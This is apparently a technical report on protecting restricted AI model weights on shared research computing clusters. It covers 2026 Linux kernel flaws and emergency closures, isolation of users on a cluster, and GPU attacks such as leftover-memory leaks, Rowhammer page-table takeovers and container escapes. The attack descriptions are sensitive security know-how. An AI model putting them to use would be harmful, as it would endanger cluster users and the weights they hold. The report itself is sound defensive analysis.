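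Bad Epoll became public on Friday 3 July, after security researcher Jaeyoung Chung found it by hand. A 2023 change had introduced it and a second flaw into about 2,500 lines of code. *Bad Epoll Flaw Gives Attackers Root Access on Linux and Android* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had found the second flaw but missed Bad Epoll. GhostLock, which followed within days, had been in Linux for nearly 15 years. VEGA, an AI tool from Nebula Security, found it, according to Linux Magazine's *New Vulnerability Discovered in Linux Kernel*. AI also helped to find Copy Fail.

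The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) closed its three clusters after a critical flaw was announced that Friday. VUB-HPC (2026) does not name the flaw, though the date fits Bad Epoll. Staff ended all open sessions but let the scheduler keep running queued jobs, and they requeued jobs that could not finish by Monday. They reopened Hydra and Anansi at 09:00 on Monday and Sofia, the largest, at 14:00. If they closed everything on the Friday, users were locked out of Hydra and Anansi for 57 to 81 hours and out of Sofia for five hours longer. The university found no sign of a breach on any of the clusters.

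Other centres followed the next week. NHR@FAU (2026), the national computing centre in Erlangen, took all its systems offline on 8 July. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) shows that the company was still preparing its fixes for GhostLock that evening. Instead of waiting for them, the Erlangen staff built a corrected kernel for the clusters that run AlmaLinux 9, and the first of these was running jobs again by 16:00 on 9 July. Most of the remaining machines came back over the next day. According to Pingoru's *HPC cluster Rocket is temporarily unavailable due to ongoing security fixes* (2026), the University of Tartu closed its cluster for 18 hours over the same two flaws. It closed the cluster again later that month, for about 24 hours, because of a third flaw.

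EGI's vulnerability group did not think Bad Epoll alone justified shutting users out, and its advisory, *Linux kernel vulnerability "Bad Epoll"* (2026), did not recommend it. The advisory pointed out that the published attack did not work on the version 9 kernels of the Red Hat family, but also that shutting users out was the only protection without a patch. VUB had to decide four days before the advisory appeared, with a weekend ahead. Closing the cluster to users seems right, particularly since the queue kept running and the university lost little computing time. A centre that holds restricted weights would have even more reason to close.

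### Singapore's two incidents

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, has warned that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers is shrinking rapidly. The country's research computing had two security incidents in 2026. The first, on 22 May, compromised the national supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A, which was out of service for more than two weeks while staff rebuilt it and scanned users' home directories for malware. The National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) told users to replace their passwords and SSH keys. It then disabled key logins and allowed only passwords, which exposes users again to the kind of password theft that Stakkato relied on.

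On 24 July an incident affected Exanet, the scientific network of the research agency A*STAR. The agency's IT staff blocked SSH and remote desktop connections across the network and aimed to restore them by 7 August. NSCC's *Temporary blocking of SSH and RDP in Exanet till 7 August 2026* (2026) reported no sign of any effect on the supercomputer. A*STAR's researchers could still lose their usual access to it for two weeks because of a problem on a network that the supercomputing centre did not run.

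Tan (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Written reply to PQ on Release of investigation reports into cybersecurity incidents* that investigators had found no evidence of data theft in either case. The government will not publish their reports because it says they could help attackers. That is a fair worry, but without the reports other centres can't learn whether the intruders on ASPIRE 2A used one of the Linux flaws that had become public in the weeks before. In August, NSCC began patching the machine's login nodes every month, in a two-hour window that its notice *ASPIRE 2A OS Patch on 7 August 2026 from 3pm to 5pm* (2026) announced the same day.

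### What each way of patching costs

None of these centres has published a full account of the computing time it lost, but the scale can be roughly estimated. Suppose all of a cluster's GPUs are busy with week-long jobs that started at different times. The average job then has 84 hours left to run, and draining the cluster leaves each GPU idle for an average of 84 hours unless short jobs fill the gaps. Killing every job wastes just as much time, because the average job has already run for 84 hours. If the jobs save a snapshot every hour, killing them wastes only half an hour each on average.

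The table applies this to the main options, assuming that a restart takes one hour and an emergency closure lasts eight hours, as it did for Norway's supercomputers.

| Option | Computing time lost | How long the cluster stays exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual update, after draining | 84,000 GPU hours a year | Six months on average, and up to a year |
| Rolling update: each node restarts when its job ends | 1,000 GPU hours per update | A week or so after a fix is available |
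| Paired head nodes | Almost none, but the centre has to buy and run a second set | Hours for the head nodes; no change for the compute nodes |
| Emergency closure, all jobs killed | 8,000 GPU hours, plus 500 with hourly snapshots or 84,000 with none | Usually less than a day after disclosure |
| Emergency closure, jobs left running | Little, as long as the queue lasts | Less than a day for new logins; until the restart for jobs already submitted |

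Annual updates compare poorly with more frequent ones. Ten eight-hour closures a year would idle the hypothetical cluster for about as long as one annual drain, provided its users save snapshots. A cluster that had its annual update in early April 2026 would have entered the summer vulnerable to all nine flaws on Wisconsin's list.

Rolling updates are the least disruptive way to patch compute nodes, but they are slow. The Ohio Supercomputer Center began one on 11 June, starting with the login nodes, without disturbing any running jobs. Six days later, 29 compute nodes across three clusters were still waiting for the update, according to OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026). That is a small share of the machines, but one unpatched node may be enough to expose the shared storage. Patching deadlines also leave little time for this method. For a flaw announced on 7 July, EGI SVG's *Linux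 kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) allowed eight days, which is about as long as a cluster like Bath's needs to drain.

For its next system, Bath bought two sets of head nodes, the computers that users log in to and that manage the cluster. Staff can update the idle set, test it and then move everyone across. This protects the nodes where most users arrive, but staff still have to patch the compute nodes, where the jobs run.

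Some centres switch off the vulnerable part of the kernel until they can install a fix. Erlangen did this in May for a flaw that let ordinary users read protected files. NHR@FAU's *Temporary software problems on all clusters* (2026) reports that the stopgap broke debugging tools and a command for downloading containers (packaged software), but a corrected kernel arrived three days later. Tartu learned that its initial stopgap against Copy Fail did not work on Red Hat or SUSE systems, according to UTHPC's *Possible temporary service interruptions due to Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)*.

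Advance warning makes the choice much easier. In August the University of California, Davis, learned of flaws in Slurm that could give users extra privileges on its clusters. The scheduler's developer, SchedMD, withheld the details and scheduled a fix for 2 September. Nine days before that date, UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) told users that jobs would not start if they would still be running on 2 September. Most jobs could therefore finish normally, and attackers had no published details to work from. A fix for Copy Fail existed four weeks before the flaw became public, which would have been enough time to drain even Bath's cluster if the distributors had had packages ready.

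Without a warning, a centre with restricted weights would probably do best to close logins on the day of disclosure, disconnect the storage that holds the weights, and restart nodes as their jobs end. The rest of the cluster could keep computing in the meantime. Limiting jobs to one day would also cut the average drain from 84 idle hours per GPU to 12 and let a rolling update finish in about a day. However, researchers whose programs can't save their progress could no longer run anything that takes longer than a day.

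## Keeping users apart on the same cluster

The emergency closures of 2026 were a response to flaws that let ordinary users gain root. But on a cluster with default settings, users can learn a lot about each other's work without exploiting any flaw.

Texas Tech HPCC's *Security and Privacy* describes what users can see of each other's work on a cluster shared by thousands of researchers. The queue shows everyone's jobs, including the owner's ID, the job's name, the nodes it uses and how long it has been running. On a node, users can also see the names and command lines of other people's programs. The university therefore tells users never to put passwords or access tokens in job names, file names or commands. SchedMD's Slurm scheduler makes all of its information visible to every user by default, though an operator can hide it.

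Linux keeps three sets of permissions for each file: one for its owner, one for a named group and one for everybody else. On a cluster, "everybody else" means all users who can log in, according to *Unix File Permissions*, a guide from NERSC, a US national computing centre. At the University of California, Riverside, new files were readable by everybody else until 19 February 2026, and UCR HPCC's *File Permission Advice* notes that most Linux systems have the same default unless an administrator changes it. A closed folder protects the files inside it, so the default does most harm in folders that people have opened to share something.

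The network inside a cluster is usually open too. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) explains that clusters have traditionally let users connect freely from node to node and left each program to check who is connecting. Many programs don't check. The University of Copenhagen's computer science department (DIKU) warns its users that anyone with access to the cluster can reach their notebook (a coding page that runs in a browser) unless they set a password.

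People now serve language models in the same way. NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE* shows users of a cancer research cluster how to run a model on a compute node and reach it by the node's name, with the access key set to "not-needed". Virginia Tech ARC's example does set a key for a server that answers requests from anywhere in the cluster. However, the key is in the command that starts the server, and Texas Tech warns against putting secrets there. If a safety researcher served a model without refusals on an open network and set no key, every user of the cluster could send it prompts without access to the weights.

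### Why not virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a user who gains root inside one normally controls only that machine. But Isambard doesn't use virtual machines because they add a layer of software between programs and the hardware.

Some centres have used virtual machines for part of their work. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021) describes a service that ran virtual machines through Slurm on the Dutch supercomputer Cartesius, with no change to the existing machine. Its developers had not yet automated the reservation of nodes or encrypted the storage. These gaps may be acceptable for a few projects with medical records, but the service would be hard to offer to thousands of users.

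Prout and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted every user to feel alone on the machine. They kept a single shared operating system and looked for each place where users could observe or disturb one another.

### Hiding programs and jobs

The simplest of their measures is a Linux setting that hides other users' programs and command lines. It does not reduce performance, but support staff who are not full administrators can no longer see which user is overloading a node. The centre therefore wrote a tool that lets approved staff see everything for one session. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends the same setting and warns that it can disrupt monitoring services.

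In November 2020 this setting protected MIT's clusters from CVE-2020-27746, a Slurm flaw that nobody there had known about. When a user asked Slurm to display a program's window on their own screen, Slurm could expose the secret that protects the connection, and another user watching the node's process information at the right moment might steal it (Kaplan 2020, Red Hat bug tracker). MIT's clusters already hid that information, so the flaw was harmless there before anyone installed the fix.

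This is good evidence for layered defence, though on a small scale. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-27746* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or "low", and the flaw affected only jobs that had requested the display feature. A kernel flaw such as Copy Fail is a harder test because process hiding, file permissions and MIT's firewall all depend on the node's kernel, so a user who gains root can get past all of them on that node.

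MIT also configures Slurm to show users only their own jobs and usage records, though root and Slurm's own account can still see every record. A job's name or working directory can reveal who has an interesting model and where it is. The setting can slow the scheduler down. Hamel (2018), in *Mitigate excessive CPU usage during "squeue -u" with privatedata*, reported that some users' scripts were querying the queue dozens of times a second. With thousands of other people's jobs in the queue, Slurm spent all its time checking which ones each user was allowed to see. Hamel's site began correcting the scripts and suggested that Slurm run its quickest check first.

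### One user per node

By default, Slurm can run several users' jobs on one node. At MIT, once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can join it. Prout and colleagues adopted this policy largely for reliability, because one job that runs out of memory can crash a node and everything on it. The policy also removes the chance to spy on another user's job on the same node. *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) lists such abuse of shared nodes as a major threat.

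This is probably the most useful of MIT's measures once an attacker has gained root, because no other user's programs are running on the attacker's node and so its memory holds no one else's model to copy. The attacker may still be able to reach weights on the shared storage.

This policy can leave hardware idle. The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier needs two of the four GPUs on an Isambard-AI node. If Isambard had this policy, a ten-hour test would waste 20 GPU hours on the other two, unless the same researcher had something else to run on them. Byun, Reuther and colleagues (2024) report in *LLload* that short debugging jobs and notebooks at MIT occupied so many whole nodes that large jobs ran short of nodes. In response, the centre set aside some nodes for users to share again. Users also still share the login and data transfer nodes. All this sharing is one reason Prout and colleagues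 hide processes as well.

Users can recover some of the loss by running several of their own jobs on each GPU. Byun, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Sharing with Triples Mode*, trained an image-recognition model 12 times on a node with two GPUs. The runs took 10.8 hours one after another and 4.2 hours with six at a time. Most of that gain came from using the second GPU, which was idle during the one-at-a-time runs, and sharing the GPUs added a little under 40 per cent. A much smaller model gained far more, because four copies could run on each GPU with almost no loss of speed. A large language model that fills the GPU's memory would gain nothing.

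Two further rules support the policy:

- **Login limits.** Users can open an SSH connection only to compute nodes where they have a job running. Someone with a stolen account therefore can't wander through the cluster looking for other people's work, though they can still use the login nodes and submit jobs of their own.
- **GPU assignment.** Where users do share a node, the system makes each GPU visible only to the user who has been given it. The centre also clears a GPU's memory after each job, since the hardware does not do this by itself.

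### Files that only a group can open

On an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a file decides who else can read it. At MIT, users can't open their home directories to anyone, and changes to the kernel stop them from making any file readable by everybody else. They can share files only through approved project groups they belong to.

Each group has one or more "data stewards", usually the project's leaders, who approve every new member and are responsible for what the group stores. This prevents the most common accident, in which someone opens a folder to everyone on the cluster because a colleague can't read a file. It doesn't stop someone who belongs to two groups from copying files between them.

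Some users find the arrangement bureaucratic because they have to ask staff to create a group and then name its members. Prout and colleagues see the complaints as a chance to teach people about licences and the legal handling of data. That seems fair for restricted weights, which usually come with conditions, but less convincing when a student wants to show a friend a plot.

Evidence on how much sharing such rules would prevent is limited. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) examined the folder permissions of 1,964 researchers on a Texas cluster where folders were closed unless the owner opened them, and found little sharing between users. But the study was done long before researchers passed around large AI models and training sets. MIT handles such files through support staff, who can make a widely used model or dataset readable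 to all.

Other centres correct permissions afterwards. Livermore Computing (2020), which serves a US nuclear weapons laboratory, monitors its shared directories and removes access for everybody else unless the owner has a written exemption. University of Utah CHPC (2023) runs a script that resets permissions on home directories. On its general machines, the script only stops other people from changing the contents, while on its machines for protected data it removes all access except the owner's. Riverside's new default is milder still, because users can restore the old one with one line in a settings file.

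These methods may leave a file open to other users for a while, but they are easier to maintain than MIT's kernel changes, which its staff have to carry into every update, including emergency ones. Prout and colleagues don't say how much work that is. They did persuade Lustre's developers to include the part that concerned Lustre.

### Checking who owns a connection

MIT's firewall checks which user owns each end of a connection. An ordinary firewall allows or blocks connections by machine and service, which is little help on a cluster, where a researcher's new program may run on any node.

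When one program tries to connect to another, the firewall holds the first packet and queries both nodes to find out who owns each program. It allows the connection if the same user owns both, or if the connecting user belongs to the group the receiving program runs under. A researcher can share a notebook or model server with a project by starting it under the project's group. Everyone else on the cluster gets an error, even if the researcher forgot to set a password.

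In the 2016 tests, the firewall did not noticeably slow large transfers, because it checks only the start of each connection. It did slow programs that open connections very rapidly. Opening 1,000 to 7,000 connections and sending one byte over each took about 90 per cent longer, and the slowdown was greater under heavier loads. For the lighter loads, a library that announced connections in advance cut the slowdown to about 35 per cent. Most AI jobs open their connections once and then move a great deal of data, so the firewall should hardly slow them.

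The firewall cannot stop every case of one node reading another's memory directly. Most programs set up these transfers over an ordinary connection, which the firewall can block, but some do not. Prout and colleagues list these unblocked transfers among the remaining leaks, along with file names in shared temporary folders and one type of connection between programs on the same node.

Isambard-AI's fast network, Slingshot, needs a different solution. Friese, Eleliemy and Haus (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, found Slingshot's software unsuitable for secure use by several tenants, because it was designed for machines that mostly serve one tenant at a time. Slingshot's fastest traffic bypasses the kernel, so ordinary network rules have little effect on it. The switches can instead enforce numbered labels, delivering data only between programs with the same label. Watson,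 Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, point out that giving containers on the same node separate labels takes extra work.

### Containers as packaging and as a boundary

A container bundles a program with the libraries it needs. Unlike a virtual machine, it uses the node's own kernel, so a kernel flaw that gives root may let a program break out of the container. Guo includes such escapes among the threats to compute nodes.

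The MIT centre uses containers only to package software. It supports Apptainer, a container system made for shared clusters, in which a program has the same rights and restrictions as the user running it. Users have to build containers on their own computers because building one requires administrator rights. The centre objects to containers mostly because they create clutter. People copy them, modify them and forget them, and after a few years the shared storage is full of old software, some of it with known flaws. The centre therefore allows containers only for users and teams with a good reason.

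Bristol has tried to make containers separate users reliably, partly because users at the AI Security Institute want to keep models running in isolation. Watson and colleagues took a group of Isambard-AI's nodes out of the normal queue and ran them with Kubernetes, which many cloud companies use to manage containers. Each workload gets its own Slingshot label, which the system ties to an identifier that programs inside the container can't change. In a preliminary test, two containers communicated while a third tried to listen in, and it failed even though the team had given it the credentials of one of the other two.

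Running under Kubernetes increased the time very small messages took to arrive from 2.22 to 3.11 microseconds, and the labels added no measurable delay. The top speed for large transfers stayed the same. A 405-billion-parameter model that the team ran across two nodes produced text about three times as fast as in the centre's recommended set-up. Watson and colleagues think they had optimised their version by accident, so the result mainly shows that isolation need not slow a large model down.

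The system is not ready for general use. Containers that need the fast network currently run with privileged settings, which Watson and colleagues say "undermines the intent of the isolation model". Each network card can support only three isolated containers. One component began as software for farm sensors and has had no activity for more than a year. For now, a centre with restricted weights would do better to give each tenant whole nodes than to rely on containers to separate them.

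### Five people, one model and 2,000 users

Suppose a group of five researchers keeps our 140 GB model, whose weights are restricted, on a cluster with 2,000 users. One of the researchers has saved it in an open shared folder with the default Linux permissions.

| Action | With default settings | With MIT's measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the weights | All 2,000 users | The five members |
| Question the model while a member is serving it | All 2,000 users, unless the server requires a key | The member who started it, or all five if that member chooses |
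| See the job's name and command line | All 2,000 users for the name; those on the same node for the command line | The job's owner and approved support staff |
| Give another user access | Any member, perhaps by accident | A data steward, by adding the user to the group |
| Read the weights after gaining root on a node | Anyone who manages it, depending on how the storage is set up | The same |
| Read the weights as an administrator | Every administrator with root on the storage or on a node that can access it | The same |

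The measures matter most when someone steals a login. If each of the 2,000 accounts independently has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, about 20 would be stolen annually. With default settings, any one of them would be enough to copy the model. With MIT's measures, the thief needs one of five particular accounts, and the chance that at least one of those is stolen in a year is about 5 per cent. But when a new kernel flaw appears, any of the 2,000 accounts may again be enough until staff install the fix, so a centre that separates its users well still has to patch quickly.

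None of these measures keeps administrators out. At Texas Tech, administrators and the university's security staff may open users' files regardless of permissions, to manage the storage or investigate an incident, and a researcher's faculty sponsor can also ask for access. The university tells users to keep sensitive data off the cluster. Riverside considers permissions inadequate for its two most sensitive classes of data. Someone with root on a node can generally read the memory of the containers running there, although Bristol's design for medical research describes each tenant's area as opaque to the host. The five researchers would need confidential computing to protect the weights from administrators as well.

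## Sharing a GPU: leftover data, memory faults and broken containers

A student trying out a small model in a notebook may need 5 GB of memory on a GPU that has 96. Giving each user a whole GPU wastes expensive hardware, and giving each a whole node, as MIT does, wastes more, so many centres let several people share one GPU. The kernel keeps their files and ordinary programs apart, but separation inside the GPU depends on its driver and hardware, and researchers have found failures in both.

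Our 140 GB model takes up most of the memory on two 96 GB GPUs, leaving little room for anyone else. The next user of those GPUs may still find some of the model's data there, and anyone who takes control of the node can read all of it.

### Five ways to share

In the simplest arrangement, Slurm gives the whole GPU to one user's job and reassigns it to another user when the job ends.

Programs that share an NVIDIA GPU take turns by default. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a hardware scheduler that gives each program a slice of time. Each program has its own set of memory addresses, and the driver keeps page tables that translate these addresses into locations on the memory chips. A program can't use an address outside its own page tables, but all the programs' data sit on the same chips.

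NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at the same time, so that small ones can together use its full capacity. The programs have separate address spaces but share the caches, small and fast stores of recently used data. MPS normally serves one user at a time, which suits a researcher with many small jobs, but some container services use it to run different users' programs on one GPU.

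MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the GPU hardware itself into partitions. An 80 GB H100 supports up to seven partitions of about 10 GB each, enough for a model with 4 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found that some activity in one partition affects timing in another, so the division is not perfect.

A virtual GPU gives a virtual machine what looks like its own card. Each machine gets a fixed share of the physical card's memory, and the machines either take turns on the computing units or get one MIG partition each.

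| Mode | Memory | Main cache | Computing units | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user at a time | All of it, though the last user's data may remain | Not shared | Not shared | Affect one user |
| Time slicing | Separate addresses on the same chips | Shared | Users take turns | A program's own crash affects one user; a hardware error can affect all |
| MPS | Separate addresses on the same chips | Shared | Users run at the same time | A serious error in one program can stop the others |
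| MIG | Separate channels and controllers | Separate parts | Separate | Mostly confined to one partition |
| Virtual GPU | A fixed share for each virtual machine | Shared, unless built on MIG | Users take turns, unless built on MIG | A crash inside one machine leaves the others running; a hardware error can affect all |

### What the last user left behind

When a program ends, its data can stay in the GPU's memory until something overwrites it, and another user's program may be able to read it first. Academic researchers had demonstrated this on NVIDIA GPUs, even between virtual machines, well before Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested GPUs from a wider range of makers in *LeftoverLocals*.

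Sorensen and Khlaaf tested for leaks in local memory, a small scratchpad that each computing unit in a GPU uses during a calculation. One program filled it with known values while another, running as a separate process, checked whether it could read them. The second program could read them on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed the same leak on some GPUs from Imagination. They found no leak on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm.

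On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. A 7-billion-parameter language model runs many such programs to answer a question, and the leaks added up to about 181 MB per question, enough for a second user to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

This would be a poor way to steal weights, because each leak is about 0.004 per cent of the size of our model and much of it is intermediate results. Such leaks are more serious for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a thief may want the answer itself.

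Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips but left some older devices exposed, and Qualcomm issued new firmware for some of its products. AMD announced an operating mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running at the same time. The mode is off by default, so a cluster with affected AMD GPUs is protected only if an administrator has turned it on.

NVIDIA's good result covers local memory but not the much larger main memory, where the weights are. MIT's centre clears main memory after every job. Clusters usually do this with a script that the scheduler runs when a job ends. The script stops any program the user has left running, then overwrites the GPU's memory or resets the card. If the script fails, Slurm can keep the node out of service until someone checks it.

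Clearing a GPU's memory takes very little time. Isambard-AI's GPUs can write up to about 4 TB a second, so overwriting 96 GB should take a few hundredths of a second. Starting the program or resetting the card takes longer, but the total delay is trivial next to a ten-hour job. Linux also keeps copies of recently read files in the node's ordinary memory, so much of the 140 GB model could still be there after our test. The next user can't read these copies without root access, but a flaw like Copy Fail would give them that access, so a centre with restricted weights should also clear the copies or restart the node.

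None of this helps while two users are active on the same GPU. The driver then has to clear each piece of memory before giving it to another program, and staff can't easily check that it does.

### Flipping bits in someone else's memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly at high speed can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit changes. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers described it in ordinary computer memory in 2014.

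Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on NVIDIA graphics cards. They tested four banks (sections of memory) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, for 30 hours each and got eight bit flips in total. The same tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and on a laptop's RTX 3080 produced none. Flips of this kind in a model's weights were enough to damage its accuracy badly.

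NVIDIA told customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD's *GPUHammer* notice also pointed to ECC on its own GDDR6 cards. With ECC, the GPU stores a few extra bits with each small block of data, which let it correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can go undetected.

On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory (3 GB on a 48 GB A6000) and slows programs by up to 10 per cent. Researchers found two cloud companies renting out workstation cards with ECC off by default, evidently because the companies decided it wasn't worth the lost memory and speed.

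### From flipped bits to control of the node

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026), *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) all describe attacks that use flipped bits to change the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program can use. An attacker who can alter these tables can give their own program access to another program's memory, which is a more serious problem than damaged accuracy.

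GPUBreach demonstrates attacks on an A6000 GPU with ECC turned off. An ordinary user's program copied about 16 GB of another process's memory, which held the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, in a minute and a half. At that speed, copying 140 GB would take about 13 minutes, although a model of that size would have to be spread over several such cards. The program also copied secret encryption keys. In another test, changing a single instruction in a shared NVIDIA software library while it was in GPU memory cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the attack, because it left them unchanged.

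The attack then spread from the GPU to the rest of the computer. Most servers have an IOMMU, a piece of hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The attacks in *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* needed the IOMMU to be off, but *GPUBreach* gained root even with it on, because NVIDIA's driver used data from the GPU without checking it. This matters even for a cluster that never lets two people share a GPU, because one user alone on a card could take over the node and from there might reach the shared storage.

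The team reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice. Better checks in the driver would block the route around the IOMMU. The driver could also make page tables harder to damage by keeping them well away from users' data. ECC stopped the version of the attack that the team demonstrated, so NVIDIA's original advice still held for a few months.

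### When error correction fails

It stopped being enough in August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a far more intense form of the attack. With ECC off, the new attack produced about 114,000 bit flips per GB of memory on the A6000, compared with between 16 and 758 for earlier attacks. It produced more than 70,000 per GB on both the RTX A4000 and A4500, and about 377,000 on the A5000.

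With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small block. Across the four cards, the team counted 387 double errors, which ECC would detect but couldn't correct, and two triple errors, which it would fail to detect. Most of the double errors and both triple errors occurred on the A5000.

The team then turned on ECC on the A6000. They couldn't do this on the other cards, which they rented from a cloud company that didn't offer the option. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. On these cards, one such error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the team estimated that an attacker could keep a node out of use for 5.5 hours a day. After nine errors in the same bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as faulty and became eligible for replacement, so a malicious user could also make a university lose hardware.

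They also gained root on the computer with ECC on. Preparing the attack took about four days on the A6000, and gaining control of the memory then took less than two minutes. One version relied on a triple error and worked even with the IOMMU on, while another relied on double errors and needed it off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this takeover on all four cards, but the experiments with ECC on support it only for the A6000.

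Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in April, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for US research, sent the guidance to its member sites four days later. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and reviewing who shares GPUs with whom. It also tells customers to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone won't fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

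Watching the error counts is useful because a sudden rise in corrected errors may be the first sign of an attack. But on these cards the counter largely stops after a few thousand, so a steady count doesn't rule out an attack.

### Are data-centre GPUs affected?

So far the evidence is fairly reassuring for large AI clusters. Their GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to the processor. The Toronto group's papers, *GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor*, report no bit flips in the HBM of an A100 or an A30. The strongest attack also failed on several cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40, and on an RTX 4090, which uses the related GDDR6X.

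A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a working defence, though, because attacks improve. The number of known bit flips in four memory banks of an A6000 rose from eight to about 57,000 in about a year, with no change to the card. *GPUThor* also points out that the A100's error correction has the same basic limit as the A6000's, so triple errors would defeat it if anyone found a way to cause them. The HBM3 in Isambard-AI's GPUs has additional error correction on the memory chips, which hides single flips but may not withstand several at once.

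For now the risk is greatest on smaller university clusters, which often buy workstation cards because they are cheaper. OSG told its sites to list their GPUs and memory types, and to start with shared GDDR6 machines. It noted that its pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, though no one has shown either to be vulnerable. According to The Next Web, the Toronto group planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, after which an attacker would need much less expertise. A centre with one of the four vulnerable cards should keep restricted weights off it, and preferably off any storage that the card's node can reach.

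### Containers that open onto the node

A container has to use the node's GPU driver because the driver works with the node's kernel. On systems that run containers with Docker or Kubernetes, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit usually gives a container access to the GPU and the driver's files as the container starts. The toolkit needs root to do this, so a bug in it can give root to whoever built the container.

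The cloud security company Wiz found such a mistake, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. It let a malicious container read and change the node's own files, which an attacker could use to take full control of the node. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.16.1 in its default settings, and NVIDIA rated it 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September, less than a month after Wiz reported the problem, but the fix was incomplete and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025. On 14 January 2025, NVIDIA also disclosed three more flaws in the toolkit, which it rated "high" as a group.

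Wiz found another serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in 2025 and demonstrated it at a hacking competition in Berlin that May. Like the earlier flaw, it scored 9.0 and let a container take over the node. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July and offered a setting that turned off the faulty part for anyone who couldn't update at once. For both flaws, Wiz estimated that more than a third of cloud environments were running a vulnerable version.

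Both attacks required someone to run a container that the attacker had prepared. Researchers routinely bring their own containers to an academic cluster or download them from strangers, so the attacker might be a user of the cluster or an outsider who published a useful container.

Many research clusters were probably safe from these two flaws because they use Apptainer, whose standard GPU option connects the driver's files without the toolkit. The danger is greater at centres that adopt cloud tools, as Bristol has done in its trial of Kubernetes on Isambard-AI. These centres gain better network separation but must keep another program with root access up to date.

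The toolkit is relatively easy to update. It isn't part of the kernel, so staff can replace it without restarting the node or killing jobs. A delay of months is therefore harder to justify here than when a centre is waiting for a new version of Lustre.

### What a whole node solves

The table shows how the three kinds of failure affect each way of sharing a GPU. In it, "the node" includes everything an intruder with root could reach from the node.

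| Arrangement | Leftover data | Rowhammer on a vulnerable card | Escape from a container |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user at a time on each GPU | Possible until staff clear the memory | No one else's data on the card, but the node is at risk | The node is at risk, including jobs on its other GPUs |
| Time slicing | Possible if the driver fails to clear memory between programs | Other users' data and the node are at risk | The same |
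| MPS | As for time slicing | As for time slicing | The same |
| MIG | Separate memory during use; needs clearing before a new user | Not demonstrated; most GPUs with MIG have HBM | The same |
| Virtual GPU | Needs clearing before a new user | GPUBreach's method fails where virtual GPUs take turns; other set-ups are less certain | Stops at the virtual machine, unless the attacker has a second flaw |
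| Whole node for one user, GPU memory cleared afterwards | Removed | No one else's data on the card, but the node is at risk | No other jobs on the node, but the node is at risk |

Giving a whole node to one user at a time and clearing its GPU memory afterwards prevents users from reading data left by earlier jobs of other users. It also prevents Rowhammer attacks on a neighbour's data on the same card. The other attacks still work for a user alone on a node, who might then reach the shared storage where the 140 GB model stays between jobs.

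A centre can limit this by letting only the nodes currently assigned to a restricted project connect to the storage that holds its weights. An intruder with root on any other node would then be unable to read them from that storage. An intruder who had root on one of the project's nodes before it was assigned may have left a program behind, and clearing the GPU won't remove it. Staff should therefore restart those nodes from a clean copy of the operating system before the project's jobs begin.

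## What GPU side channels reveal, and what they do not

A side channel leaks information through the effects that programs have on each other when they share hardware. When two programs need the same cache or connection, each sometimes has to wait, so a program that keeps timing its own work can tell when the other is busy, and perhaps what kind of work it is doing. This requires no flipped bits or faulty containers, and file permissions don't stop it because the spying program never opens the other's files.

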